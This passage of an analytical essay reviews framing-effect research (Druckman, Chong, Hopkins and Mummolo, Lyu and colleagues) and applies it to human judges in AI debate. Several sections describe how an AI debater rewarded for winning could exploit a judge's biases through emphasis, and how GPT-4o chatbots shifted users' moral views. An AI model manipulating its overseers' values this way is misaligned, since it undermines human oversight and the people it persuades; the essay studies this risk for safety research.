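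An experiment by the psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie shows how that last mechanism can work even with logically equivalent descriptions. They gave participants a full cup of water and an empty one, had them pour half the water from one into the other, and then asked for either the "half-full" or the "half-empty" cup. People who heard "half-empty" were more likely to choose the cup that had started full. The two phrases describe the same amount of water, but people use them in different circumstances, so a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice.

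This explains well why people respond to frames at all, but it is a weaker defence of any particular response, because a frame can communicate something without the listener moving by the right amount. A judge who learns that a speaker cares about open space has some evidence that open space matters, but perhaps only enough to move the weight from 0.50 to 0.52. If the weight moves to 0.65, most of the change is unjustified. The inference also depends on the speaker trying to be helpful and stressing what they think the listener needs to know. People mostly do this in ordinary conversation, but a debater stresses what will win the debate.

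### Colin Powell and Jerry Springer

In *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (2001), James Druckman tested whether listeners consider who is doing the emphasising. Participants read a statement about government aid to the poor that stressed either the humanitarian case for helping people in need or the cost to the government. Some read that the statement came from Colin Powell, the retired general who became US Secretary of State that year, and others that the same words came from Jerry Springer, the host of a television talk show famous for its on-air fights. The choice of frame changed people's opinions when the source was Powell but not when it was Springer. Similarly, frames about a Ku Klux Klan rally worked when Druckman attributed them to the *New York Times* but not when he attributed them to the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid.

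In Druckman's interpretation, people look to credible speakers for guidance on which considerations matter and ignore speakers who have nothing to teach them. On this account, the listener delegates part of the decision, like a patient who asks a doctor which side effects to worry about. This fits his review of the field, where he acknowledges isolated cases of incompetence but finds that citizens generally use frames "in a competent and well-reasoned manner."

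The experiment is strong evidence that emphasis does not work automatically. Springer's statement reminded readers of needy families in the same words as Powell's and with the same prominence. If that reminder were enough to change an opinion, the name at the top should not have mattered.

It is less clear that the participants were reasoning well. An argument about how much a value should weigh is as good from Springer as from Powell, so someone who ignores a sound one because of the speaker has missed a reason. Ignoring Springer makes more sense if the statement relied on factual claims that readers could not check, or if it only gave the speaker's opinion about what matters. Powell's authority is also questionable, since his distinguished career did not make him an expert on poverty, and the participants may have been responding to his general prestige.

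A deeper objection is that expertise about a case does not give someone authority over another person's values. A planner may know that a particular field is irreplaceable without being an expert on how much this judge should care about irreplaceable fields compared with affordable homes. The judge can reasonably defer to the planner on facts about the field, but it is doubtful that the judge should also adopt the planner's priorities. In practice the two are hard to separate, because "this is what matters here" can express either the planner's knowledge or the planner's priorities.

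### A debater who is paid to win

The idea of emphasis as guidance fits a debater much less well than it fits Powell. A few lines of probability show why. Say the judge starts out thinking it equally likely that open space does or does not deserve extra weight in this case. How much the judge should learn from a speech that emphasises open space depends on how much more often the speaker would give that speech if the extra weight were deserved:

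odds after the speech = odds before × (chance of the speech if open space deserves extra weight ÷ chance of the speech if it does not)

An honest adviser might emphasise open space in 80% of the cases where it deserves extra weight and 20% of the cases where it does not. The ratio is 4, so the emphasis should raise the judge's confidence that open space deserves extra weight from 50% to 80%. A debater assigned to defend the growth limit could give the same speech word for word, but would emphasise open space in almost every case. If the figures are 95% and 90%, the ratio is about 1.06 and the judge's confidence should rise from 50% to about 51%.

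An AI debater is rewarded in training when the judge picks its side. In the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed, each debater states its own answer, so its choice of side could be informative, unlike an assigned side. But the choice reveals what the debater expects this judge to accept. If the judge gives scenery too much weight, a well-trained debater will choose the side with the scenery, so its emphasis is poor evidence about the town, though good evidence about the judge.

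The judge can sometimes learn more from what a debater leaves out. A debater defending the growth limit would gain by pointing out that the fields protect the town from floods, so if it never mentions floods, the judge can suspect that the fields give little protection. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a sceptical decision-maker can sometimes get to the truth by listening to interested parties, provided they can hide facts but cannot lie about them. This reasoning works for floods because somebody can check a claim about flooding, but the weight on open space is not a fact that a debater could disclose or hide.

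Druckman's experiments offer some hope that judges would discount a debater's emphasis, since his participants discounted sources they had no reason to trust. But the participants responded to how credible a source seemed. An AI debater may know far more about town planning than the judge and write with assurance, so it could seem as credible as Powell while having no stake in guiding the judge well. A judge who knows this can still use the debater's facts and arguments, which do not depend on its motives, but should give almost no weight to the fact that it kept talking about open space.

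### Agamemnon's choice

The defences considered so far depend on emphasis conveying something. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that it can be rational to value a thing differently under different descriptions, even when one knows that they describe the same thing.

One of Bermúdez's main examples comes from Greek tragedy. Agamemnon's fleet is stuck on its way to Troy, and the goddess Artemis will let it sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He also knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. Simply preferring A to B and B to A would be plainly irrational, but Bermúdez argues that each description brings out something that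 really matters about the act, and that Agamemnon's feelings about each are responses to real reasons. By contrast, most people who answer the two versions of the disease problem inconsistently do not notice that the options are the same.

The growth limit can divide a judge in a similar way. The judge might prefer saving the last fields to leaving the rules as they are, and prefer leaving the rules as they are to pricing young families out of town, while understanding that the same limit would do both. These preferences are not foolish. Bermúdez thinks a rational person in this position should try out the rival frames, so his defence of such preferences applies to a judge who keeps both descriptions in view. It does not justify a debater who hopes the judge will see only one.

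Agamemnon has to make a decision that takes account of all his reasons, but each of his two preferences counts only some of them. Once he has both descriptions, he can ask whether the will of the goddess and the needs of the fleet outweigh his daughter's life, a question that no longer depends on either frame. If his answer still depends on which description he heard last, whoever chooses the description can control his decision. As in the standard argument against cyclical preferences, a trader could charge Agamemnon a small fee to switch from failing his people to following Artemis, redescribe the act as murder, and charge him again to switch back. On this objection, Bermúdez has usefully described rational ambivalence during deliberation, but has not shown that a final verdict may rationally depend on the frame.

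Bermúdez can answer that there may be no neutral description under which the reasons support a single right answer. Sher and McKenzie similarly argue, in a published reply to him, that the rule that equivalent descriptions should not change a preference assumes rational preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent. They doubt rationality requires this. If Agamemnon has no settled preference between the options, a frame that leads him to prefer one does not contradict any preference he had.

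In the weighted sum, the judge would then have a range of acceptable weights instead of a single one. A judge who could reasonably put anything from 0.5 to 0.7 on open space would get totals from −0.5 to +0.5, so either verdict is defensible. A debater who moves the weight from 0.55 to 0.65 by repetition alone changes the verdict while keeping the judge within that range. This is probably the most plausible case for calling a response to bare emphasis rational, and many hard value questions may be like it. Even so, the judge's reasons permitted both verdicts and cannot explain why one won, so a developer who trains a model on the verdict would be rewarding it for the repetition.

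## When a shifted weight becomes a changed value

A judge who gives open space a weight of 0.65 in Monday's verdict may be back at 0.5 by Friday, or may favour open space in every planning case for years. Somebody has to question the judge again after the debate to find out which has happened.

### Duration, spread and endorsement

Three tests together come close to separating reweighting from value change. The first tests whether the shift lasts, by having the judge decide the growth limit again some weeks later without rereading the debate. The second tests whether the shift spreads to other cases that set open space against something else, such as a reservoir in a valley or a solar farm on a hillside. The third tests whether the judge endorses the shift. Somebody explains how the debater brought it about, then asks the judge whether open space should generally count for more than the judge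 used to think.

No single test is enough to show that a judge's values have changed. A judge may repeat Monday's verdict a month later to be consistent, or because of a fact about this town's fields that doesn't apply to other towns. If the other cases come up an hour after the speech, a shift that spreads to them may reflect a passing mood. People also endorse principles in interviews and then never apply them.

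The judge's standing weight has changed only if the shift lasts and carries over to other cases. A judge who endorses such a change has changed their mind, while one who doesn't has picked up a habit. For example, a planning officer might read so many complaints about spoiled views that she marks down every tall building, and be embarrassed when a colleague points this out. Her standing weight has changed, but she rejects the change.

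### How long a shift lasts

In "Dynamic Public Opinion" (2010), Chong and Druckman studied how long framing effects last. In one experiment, participants read about a proposal to limit urban sprawl, framed around either open space or housing costs, and many of them read the opposite frame in a later session. Most ended up agreeing with the frame they had read last, except those who had formed strong opinions at the first reading. Chong and Druckman concluded that there is a "general tendency of framing effects to decay over time."

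In *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) tested whether repetition changes this. They recruited 547 students and local residents for four weekly sessions and measured support for universal government health insurance on a seven-point scale. In the first session, some participants read two articles that supported the insurance by stressing inequality, and others read two that opposed it by stressing its cost. In the two middle sessions, participants read either unrelated articles or eight more with their original frame. In the last session, they read two articles for the other side. A control group read nothing relevant.

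| First frame | Middle sessions | Support in first session | Support in last session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | Unrelated articles | 5.43 | 4.47 |
| Inequality | Eight more on inequality | 5.63 | 5.40 |
| Costs | Unrelated articles | 3.75 | 5.35 |
| Costs | Eight more on costs | 3.50 | 3.82 |
| None | Unrelated articles | 4.90 | 4.95 |

When people had read only two articles, two opposing articles could reverse their opinion three weeks later, but the opinion largely held when they had read ten. The extra articles made people surer of their opinion without making it more extreme. Average certainty rose from 3.42 to 4.33 among those who kept reading about inequality, and from 3.42 to 4.23 in another group who kept reading both frames and whose opinions hardly moved. Both groups were also less willing than the control group to leave an e-mail address to receive more information about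 health care. A judge may therefore finish a long run of debates more confident and less interested in learning more, even if the emphasis was balanced.

The experiment also tested whether the frames' effect spread to other issues. The frames moved opinions on immigration and taxes, which, like health insurance, can set equality against cost. They did not move opinions on four other issues, including same-sex marriage and defence spending. The spread did not require repetition, since it appeared in the first session after only two articles. It reversed, along with opinion on health insurance, among people who then read nothing relevant until the opposing articles, but it persisted among people who had read ten articles on one side.

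That is fairly close to a changed value, but nobody asked the participants whether they now thought equality mattered more in general. Those in the repetition groups also read a different article each time, with new facts and arguments, so the result does not show what repetition alone would do.

In another version, participants could choose from 35 articles on many topics in the middle sessions. Those who had started with inequality chose about one more article per session for that side than for the other, and their support fell only from 5.56 to 5.19. Between debates, a judge who reads up on planning might, on their own, choose articles that repeat the debater's emphasis.

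### How far a shift spreads

*Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects* (Hopkins and Mummolo, 2017) measured how far a frame's effect spreads across issues. In December 2011, the experiment showed three quarters of its 3,318 American adult participants arguments from an unnamed senator about terrorism, crime, health care or economic stimulus. The rest saw no argument and served as the control group. The terrorism and crime arguments stressed security, while the health care and stimulus arguments stressed that the federal government could not be trusted to solve complicated problems. Participants then said whether federal spending should rise or fall in each of these areas and on aid to the poor.

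The table gives each argument's effect in points on a 100-point scale, in the conservative direction the senator favoured:

| Argument about | Terrorism spending | Crime spending | Health spending | Stimulus spending | Aid to the poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 4.0* | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Crime | 3.0* | 1.7 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Health care | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.7* | 1.0 |
| Stimulus | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 5.5* | 1.2 |

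An asterisk marks an effect with a p-value of 0.05 or less. On average, an argument moved opinion by 3.3 points on its own issue, 1.7 on the issue paired with it and 0.6 on the rest. Hopkins and Mummolo conclude that framing effects are narrow. They also point out that if the arguments had merely reminded people which party they supported, opinions should have moved on every partisan issue.

The spread to paired issues was uneven. The crime argument moved opinions on terrorism spending, but the terrorism argument barely moved opinions on crime spending, possibly because those opinions were harder to move in general. Some of what spread was also probably not a value. Distrust of the government's competence is a belief, and someone who forms it while reading about health care has good reason to apply it to economic stimulus. A test of spread therefore needs new cases that involve the same value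 but not the same factual claims. The cases must also be close to the original, since few people would expect a speech about meadows to affect a judge's view of defence spending.

### Chatbots that argue for one moral theory

Neither experiment involved a conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people discuss moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the most well-being.

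In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with their chatbot, typically for two or three exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that they judged the same 20 dilemmas alone.

Half the dilemmas described a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and half a similar act that would not. Suppose a person decides by outcomes with probability U, and otherwise rejects the harmful act on principle with probability D. Then:

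share of worthwhile harms rejected = (1 − U) × D

share of pointless harms rejected = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first line from the second gives U. Somebody who rejects 90% of the pointless harms and 50% of the worthwhile ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. The averages below are standardised versions of these two scores:

| Chatbot | Score | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
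|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised people's scores for the moral view it argued for. Two weeks later, about 72% of the deontological rise and 81% of the utilitarian rise remained. The scores had fallen by 0.23 and 0.16 respectively. With 60-odd people per group, those falls are too similar to support Lyu and colleagues' suggestion that the deontological shift faded while the utilitarian one stayed stable.

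The shift lasted at least two weeks. The researchers also say that people internalised the arguments, but this is harder to accept. The participants were judging dilemmas they had already discussed, and might have remembered what they or the chatbot had concluded about each. Also, nobody asked them to endorse either theory.

A second study comes closer to testing whether the shift spreads to other issues. After the dilemmas, 274 Americans rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not mentioned. According to a mediation analysis, the deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, which made them less willing to vote for each policy, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

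The 11 policies included abortion freedom, compulsory organ donation, firearm restrictions and torture of terrorists. Someone who came to care more about bodily autonomy should support the first more and the second less, but the deontological shift lowered support for both. Lyu and colleagues expected this because people who worry about doing wrong prefer to leave existing policies alone. If so, the effect that spread was mainly a reluctance to approve things. The formula cannot separate that reluctance from a principle, since D rises whenever someone rejects worthwhile harms more often, whatever the reason.

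The utilitarian result is also less reassuring than it looks. If two people start to care more about consequences but disagree about whether gun control saves lives, they will move in opposite directions on it, so the average will not change. To detect a change in weight, the researchers would have had to test, as Kinder and Sanders did, whether the same beliefs now counted for more.

### One debate and a hundred

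Hearing one debate about open space will probably reweight a judge's values without changing them, because the shift is unlikely to last unless the debate gave the judge a strong opinion or a memorable fact. The judge will most likely reach a different verdict on the growth limit, lean slightly the same way on similar planning cases that afternoon, and show little effect a month later.

A hundred debates that all stress open space can change a judge's values, even if each debate looks harmless. Suppose that every debate raises the weight on open space by 0.15, and that 99% of the rise fades before the next one. The remaining 0.0015 is far too small to detect by testing the judge after a single debate. After a hundred debates the remainders add up to 0.15, so the judge starts the next debate at 0.65 instead of 0.5.

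Real shifts may not add up so neatly. Eight further articles did not push opinions on health insurance any higher, which suggests that the effect levels off. But the same articles made the opinion last, and it carried over to immigration and taxes, so the judge of a hundred debates could well pass the tests of duration and spread. Whether judges would endorse the change is harder to predict. Some would say that a hundred debates had taught them what open space is worth, while others might be dismayed to learn that the debaters kept bringing it up because it won debates. To detect such a drift, developers would have to test judges before the first debate and again after many, using cases that no debater has argued.

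### Whether the judge had a weight to begin with

All of this assumes that the judge had a weight of 0.5 before the debate. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, doubt that people usually have such a weight in advance. When interviewers asked the same Americans the same question about relations with Russia or the level of government services twice, six months apart, only about half gave the same answer both times. Chance alone would have produced about 30%. In a Cold War survey, 37% of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% of those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia.

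Zaller and Feldman infer that people answer from whichever of their conflicting considerations come to mind. They cite Vincent Sartori, whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about guaranteed incomes. Sartori resented the undeserving rich but was also angry at "welfare cheats," and he could not decide because he did not know how much weight to give productivity. Other researchers reply that people have stable attitudes, which vague survey questions measure badly. Zaller and Feldman object that this measurement error often makes up half or more of the variation in answers, and that nobody has explained what it consists of.

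Suppose, on their view, that a judge has six considerations about housing costs and four about open space, and decides by a majority of three that come to mind at random. Without a debater, the judge supports the growth limit one time in three. If a debater makes sure that one consideration about open space is always among the three, the judge supports the limit 58% of the time. The judge had no settled weighting for the debater to change, but the debater did bias the sample, and we can measure by how much.

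Some opinions are firmer than this. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller later wrote that the sampling model was still sound, but that his book on it had understated the force of opinions that political elites cannot easily shape. A judge may already have a settled weight for honesty or family but none for open space. A debater could then distort the weight for honesty or family, but could only help to form one for open space.

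Chong and Druckman offer a standard that does not depend on the judge's prior view. They define a person's true preference as a summary of all the considerations that apply to the issue. A speech distorts the judge's preference if it leaves the verdict further from that summary, and corrects it if it brings in something the judge had overlooked. This works well for omissions but less well for weights, because judges with weights of 0.5 and 0.65 may have the same considerations in view, and summarizing those considerations also requires weights. Counting every consideration equally does not solve the problem, because a debater could make open space count three times by splitting it into views, walks and wildlife.

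### Values with no exact exchange rate

Some philosophers doubt that a complete summary would yield a single answer even in principle. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a judge cannot choose between the growth limit and the existing rules, and the council then adds a new footpath to the limit. If the two options had been exactly equal, the footpath would make the limit better, but many judges would still be stuck. A judge who could reasonably give open space any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 would be stuck too. Adding a footpath worth 0.1 raises the possible totals to between −0.4 and +0.6, which still permits either verdict.

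Ruth Chang thinks such options can be compared and are "on a par," a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Her best-known example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She also argues that a person who faces such options can commit to one and so gain a reason for choosing it.

On either view, a debater who moves the judge within the range from 0.5 to 0.7 has not distorted a correct weight, because there isn't one. Moving them to 0.9 could still be a distortion. But a judge can go wrong over several cases without ever leaving the acceptable range. Suppose the judge rules on growth limits in two towns, with different debaters in each:

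| Town | Open space | Housing costs | Weight on open space | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −4 | 0.69 | +0.14 | Support |
| B | +3 | −3.5 | 0.51 | −0.19 | Oppose |

Each verdict is defensible by itself, but the opposite pair would have protected more open space and raised housing costs less, so the judge has done worse on both values. The loss comes from letting the debaters choose a different acceptable weight each time. A judge who kept a weight of 0.6 in both towns would avoid this loss, opposing the limit in A and supporting it in B. That commitment would last, spread and have the judge's endorsement, so it would count as a change of value by all three tests. It would also protect the judge better than a series of shifts that each wore off.

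## What happens when the opponent emphasises a different value

When one debater emphasises open space, the opponent can spend just as long on the cost of housing. If the two are equally skilled, the judge's weights might end up where they began. Amsalem and Zoizner's finding that framing effects shrink when people meet competing frames gives this some support. But a small average effect can hide large shifts in opposite directions, and we can't infer from it how the judge's weights change for values that neither debater mentioned.

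### Falling back on one's own values

Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault made the best-known argument for this hope in "The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing" (2004). They objected that framing experiments had mostly shown each participant one side of an issue, while in real politics both sides frame it at once. In survey experiments on government spending for the poor and on a rally by an extremist group, they gave some respondents both frames. These respondents' opinions depended more on their existing principles, and less on the frames, than those of respondents who heard only one side.

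This may happen because hearing both sides helps people recognise which one fits their values. Somebody who cares most about liberty might turn against a rally after hearing only about the danger of violence, but support it once a second speaker mentions free speech. Lecheler (2010), in *Framing politics*, connects the result with a less flattering explanation, motivated reasoning, in which people protect their existing attitudes by discounting whatever conflicts with them. On either explanation, the debate would leave the judge's weights intact. On the second, however, the judge would also ignore good arguments about how much each value should count, which the designers of debate don't want.

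Sniderman and Theriault's argument also assumes that the judge already has a ranking of the values to return to. Vincent Sartori, who was torn over guaranteed incomes, had no such ranking, and hearing both sides would not have given him one.

### Strong and weak frames in competition

Chong and Druckman tested the idea on a larger scale in "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies" (2007). They ran two experiments, with 869 and 1,277 participants drawn from students and the general public. One was about a proposal to limit urban growth, and the other was about a rally by a hate group. The 17 conditions varied which frames people read, how often they read them, and whether the frames supported the same side.

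They could also vary frame strength, meaning how compelling an audience finds a frame. Beforehand, Chong and Druckman had asked other people to rate a range of frames, and they chose some that scored high and some that scored low. On urban growth, open space was a strong frame in favour and economic costs a strong frame against. A weak frame against the limit held that the matter was too complicated for voters to decide. The table gives some of the results, on a measure of support that runs from 0 to 1:

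| Issue | What participants read | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Rally | No frame | 0.41 |
| Rally | Strong free speech frame | 0.60 |
| Rally | Strong public safety frame | 0.26 |
| Rally | Weak frame for the rally | 0.50 |
| Rally | Weak frame for the rally and strong public safety frame | 0.26 |
| Urban growth | No frame | 0.57 |
| Urban growth | Strong open space frame | 0.70 |
| Urban growth | Strong open space frame and weak frame against the limit | 0.80 |

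The weak frame for the rally raised support by 0.09 when people read it alone. If the effects had added up, people who read it together with the safety frame would have ended at 0.41 + 0.09 − 0.15 = 0.35. They ended at 0.26, where the safety frame alone would have left them. Chong and Druckman's explanation, quoted by Lecheler, is that competition tends "to stimulate individuals to deliberate on the merits of alternative interpretations." This deliberation is the applicability step in the theory they set out the same year, and here it led readers to disregard the weaker frame.

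On urban growth, the weak frame against the limit backfired. Support for the limit was 0.10 higher among people who read that frame alongside the open space frame than among those who read the open space frame alone. The weighted sum cannot produce this result, because extra weight on a consideration that counts against the limit can only lower the total. Perhaps readers reasoned that the case against the limit must be poor if its opponents had nothing better to offer, much as a judge might draw conclusions from a debater's failure to mention floods. Whatever the reason, a weak opponent can leave the judge further from their original view than no opponent would.

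When people encountered two strong opposing frames, the frames roughly offset each other on average. A frame's strength mattered more than how often it was repeated. So in a contested debate, emphasis is most likely to help a debater who finds the right value to stress. Repeated articles did make opinions on health insurance last longer, but longer-lasting opinions don't necessarily help a debater win the debate in progress.

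### Why strength is not soundness

The experiments support the claim that competition weeds out arguments the audience finds weak, but not that it weeds out bad arguments in general. Chong and Druckman measured strength by asking people what they found compelling, and they have warned elsewhere that a strong frame need not be intellectually or morally better and may rest on exaggeration or outright lies.

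In the debate over the growth limit, one speaker might describe a meadow where children fly kites. The other might explain that building more densely in the centre would spare the town forty years of maintenance on sewers to the outskirts. The meadow would probably win easily in a pretest. The sewers may involve far more money, and a resident who studied the accounts might come to care about them a good deal, but that wouldn't make the sewer frame strong at the moment of judgment.

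This finding is also somewhat circular. If researchers call a frame strong because people rate it as persuasive, it is not surprising that it persuades people. The finding is still informative, because the pretest ratings might not have predicted which frame would win a contest, and because the weak frame did work when it was unopposed. But the winning frame was better only in the sense that people in the pretest rated it as more persuasive.

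In an AI debate, training would make the difference between a frame's strength, meaning how compelling judges find it, and its soundness more important. Two debaters rewarded for winning would both learn to avoid weak frames, especially ones that backfire, so the judge would hear only frames that similar judges find compelling. Deliberation could then no longer help by eliminating the weaker frame, since both would be strong. The judge would hear the best case for each side if an argument's strength depends on how good it is, but two well-matched appeals to vividness or prejudice if it depends on those instead.

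### Pulled away from both ends

When Chong and Druckman compared participants who put different values first, they found that equal exposure to both sides pulled people away from the position their own values favoured. This contradicts Sniderman and Theriault's conclusion that people fall back on their own values, but it is compatible with the two frames offsetting each other on average. Suppose that half of a group puts free speech first and would support the rally at 0.60, while the other half puts safety first and would support it at 0.22, for an average of 0.41. If a balanced debate moves the first half down to 0.50 and the second half up to 0.32, everyone has moved but the average is still 0.41.

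An illustration with the growth limit shows what divides the two accounts. Let each value have a pull, and let its case weight be its pull divided by the sum of all the pulls:

weight on a value = pull of that value ÷ sum of all pulls

The first assumption is that a frame multiplies the pull of the value it stresses. A judge who gives open space a pull of 0.8 and housing costs a pull of 0.2 supports the limit, with a total of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = +1. If each debater doubles the pull of a different value, the pulls become 1.6 and 0.4, but the weights are still 0.8 and 0.2. Equal frames therefore cancel exactly, whatever the judge's starting point, and the judge decides by their own values, as Sniderman and Theriault expected.

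Now assume that each frame instead adds a fixed amount, say 1.5, to the pull of the value it emphasises. The pulls become 2.3 and 1.7, so the weight on open space falls to 0.575. The total is 0.575 × 2 + 0.425 × (−3) = −0.125, so a judge who firmly favoured the limit now opposes it, even though neither debater was more skilled or spoke for longer. Equal additions move every judge towards equal weights, which is closer to what Chong and Druckman found.

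Which assumption fits better may depend on the judge. Doubling seems right for a judge who listens to each side in proportion to how much they already care about its value, while adding seems right for one who treats a well-made speech as evidence that its subject matters, whatever they thought before. A judge who tries to be impartial might well be of the second kind, and give both debaters' values similar weight because both argued well.

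Such a judge may not have made a mistake. If a committed defender of free speech learns that the last such rally ended in a stabbing, moving towards the middle is reasonable. Competing frames, like single ones, usually contain facts and arguments, so a person whose opinion no longer matches their earlier ranking of values may be better informed than before. Moving towards the middle is harder to defend if the judge already knew everything both debaters said.

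### Weights that move while the verdict stays put

Competing frames could also change how much weight the judge gives each value without changing the verdict. Hartman and Weber (2009), in *Who Said What?*, looked at both verdicts and weights, using a fictitious newspaper article about a Ku Klux Klan rally on a university campus. They varied whether a liberal or a conservative speaker put forward each frame, and asked the student participants how warmly they felt towards liberals and conservatives.

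In the first experiment, 274 students each read one frame. The frames influenced those who identified strongly with the speaker's side. Among strong conservatives who read a conservative speaker, support for the rally was 0.75 after the free speech frame and 0.31 after the public order frame. The same words from a liberal speaker had no significant effect on them, and the pattern was reversed for liberals.

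In the second, 259 students read both frames. Some saw a liberal defend free speech and a conservative worry about public order, and others saw the roles swapped. The swap had no detectable effect on support for the rally, although it should have reversed opinions if people simply followed their own side. It did affect what students thought was important. Those who identified strongly with liberals rated the importance of public order at 0.87 when the liberal speaker raised it and 0.74 when the conservative did. For strong conservatives, the ratings were 0.83 when the conservative raised it and 0.69 when the liberal did, although that difference was only marginally significant.

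Hartman and Weber interpret the result on support as a cancellation effect, but their design can't establish that because everyone in the second experiment read both frames, so there was no unframed group for comparison. They didn't find an effect of who said what, but their estimate of 0.30, with a standard error of 0.20, was imprecise enough to be compatible with either no effect or a large one.

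It is therefore doubtful that the weights moved without affecting the verdict. In the first experiment, moving from the lowest to the highest rating of public order was associated with a 0.67 drop in support for the rally. If that relationship is causal and carries over, a difference of 0.13 in importance would change support by about 0.09. An experiment of this size could easily miss a change that small, but it could still decide the verdict of a judge who was nearly undecided.

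The same data seem at first to conflict with Sniderman and Theriault's claim that hearing both sides sends people back to their values. If that claim is right, people's opinions should follow their values more closely when they hear both sides. Instead, the correlation between support for the rally and the importance of free speech was weaker in the two-sided experiment (0.36) than in the one-sided one (0.46). The correlation with the importance of public order was also weaker, at −0.27 compared with −0.39. Hartman and Weber suggest, following Brewer and Gross, that people who hear competing frames are less sure which value to rely on.

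This is weak evidence. With samples of this size, neither drop is statistically significant by the usual test for comparing correlations. The design also gives reason to expect some drop. In the one-sided experiment, a frame could push a reader's opinion and importance ratings in the same direction, making the two correlate across readers of different frames. In the two-sided experiment, everybody read both frames, which removed that source of correlation. The students also rated the values after reading the article, so the ratings don't measure the values they held beforehand.

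### Contradicting a point or changing the subject

An opponent can answer a speech about open space with a counterframe, by talking about housing costs, or with an ordinary rebuttal, by arguing that the limit would protect very little open space. Chong and Druckman's conditions mostly leave out this choice.

*Emphasis Framing Effects of Conflicting Messages* compared the two in an experiment on whaling with 199 Japanese students. All of them read a message supporting the claim that whales compete with fisheries. One group also read a message disputing that claim. Another read a message raising a different consideration, that there was no public demand for whale meat. A third group's second message was neutral.

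Support for the government's whaling policy did not differ between the groups that read opposing messages and the group that read the neutral one. But the students who read a message disputing the claim about competition between whales and fisheries held more moderate beliefs about it and rated it as less important than the other two groups did. They also produced more thoughts about it despite rating it as less important, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a consideration's importance simply follows how easily it comes to mind.

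This result is fairly encouraging for an opponent who cannot directly dispute the weight a judge gives to open space. The opponent may be able to lower that weight by attacking the belief that makes open space relevant. Students might reasonably think an uncertain claim should count for less, even if they care about fisheries as much as before. But the opponent needs a factual claim to attack, and a debater who says only true things about the fields offers few. The lower rating also did not change policy positions on average, so it is unclear how much the opponent would gain.

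### Who speaks last

Frames that offset each other when read together may not do so when read at different times. Lecheler tested this with 1,324 participants, measuring the effect of a news frame immediately and at four later points. Some participants later read the same frame again, and others read a competing one. Repetition consolidated the original effect, especially when the two readings were close together. When the frames competed, the most recent one influenced opinion most, as in Chong and Druckman's experiment on urban sprawl.

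Chong and Druckman write that when people receive messages on separate occasions, "there is no assurance that individuals will deliberately evaluate the opposing arguments." Somebody who reads the housing frame three weeks after the open space frame may barely remember the earlier one, and so may never make the comparison that eliminated weak frames in the 2007 experiments.

The growth limit example shows how speaking first can be a disadvantage. A judge who gives open space a pull of 1.6 and housing costs a pull of 1 puts a weight of about 0.62 on open space, and narrowly supports the limit. If the first debater doubles the pull of open space and the second doubles the pull of housing costs, that weight stays the same. But if the first doubling has faded to a factor of 1.5 by the time the second debater speaks, the pulls are 2.4 and 2, and the weight on open space falls to about 0.55. The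 judge then opposes the limit, only because the second debater spoke later.

The last speaker doesn't always have the advantage. In "Counterframing Effects" (2013), Chong and Druckman studied the timing and repetition of replies to an earlier frame, and found that success depends on how strong the audience's opinions already are. Listeners who update their opinions as they listen change them less readily than those who reconstruct an opinion from memory when asked. An opponent who waits may therefore benefit from one judge's fading memory but find that another judge has already decided.

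Lecheler found that participants with more political knowledge were less likely to follow the latest frame, but a repeated frame was more likely to consolidate their opinions. A knowledgeable judge might therefore resist a well-timed closing speech and still be hard to win back from a debater who had pressed the same value from the start.

In most AI debates, the statements are minutes apart and the judge can reread the transcript, so the delays in these experiments make the problem look larger than it would be. A judge who reads both opening statements in one sitting is more like the 2007 participants. Delay would matter more if a debate ran over several days, or if a judge heard one side's case in one debate and the other side's in the next.

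### A third value that neither side stresses

The arithmetic of cancelling frames works only if the debaters between them stress every value that matters. Suppose the judge of the growth limit also cares about keeping shops and cafés open in the town centre. Limiting building at the edge of town would send more customers there, so the limit scores +1.5 on this value. The judge starts with the same pull on all three values. As before, this is an illustration and does not come from an experiment:

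| Value | Score | Weight before the debate | Weight after both debaters double their own value's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | +2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Housing costs | −3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Town centre | +1.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Total | | +0.17 | −0.10 |

Before the debate, the judge would have supported the limit. The debaters then emphasise open space and housing costs equally, so the ratio between those two values stays at one to one. The judge now opposes the limit, even though the competition was balanced, because both debaters took weight away from the town centre.

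If each debater multiplies a pull by k, the total becomes:

total = (1.5 − k) ÷ (2k + 1)

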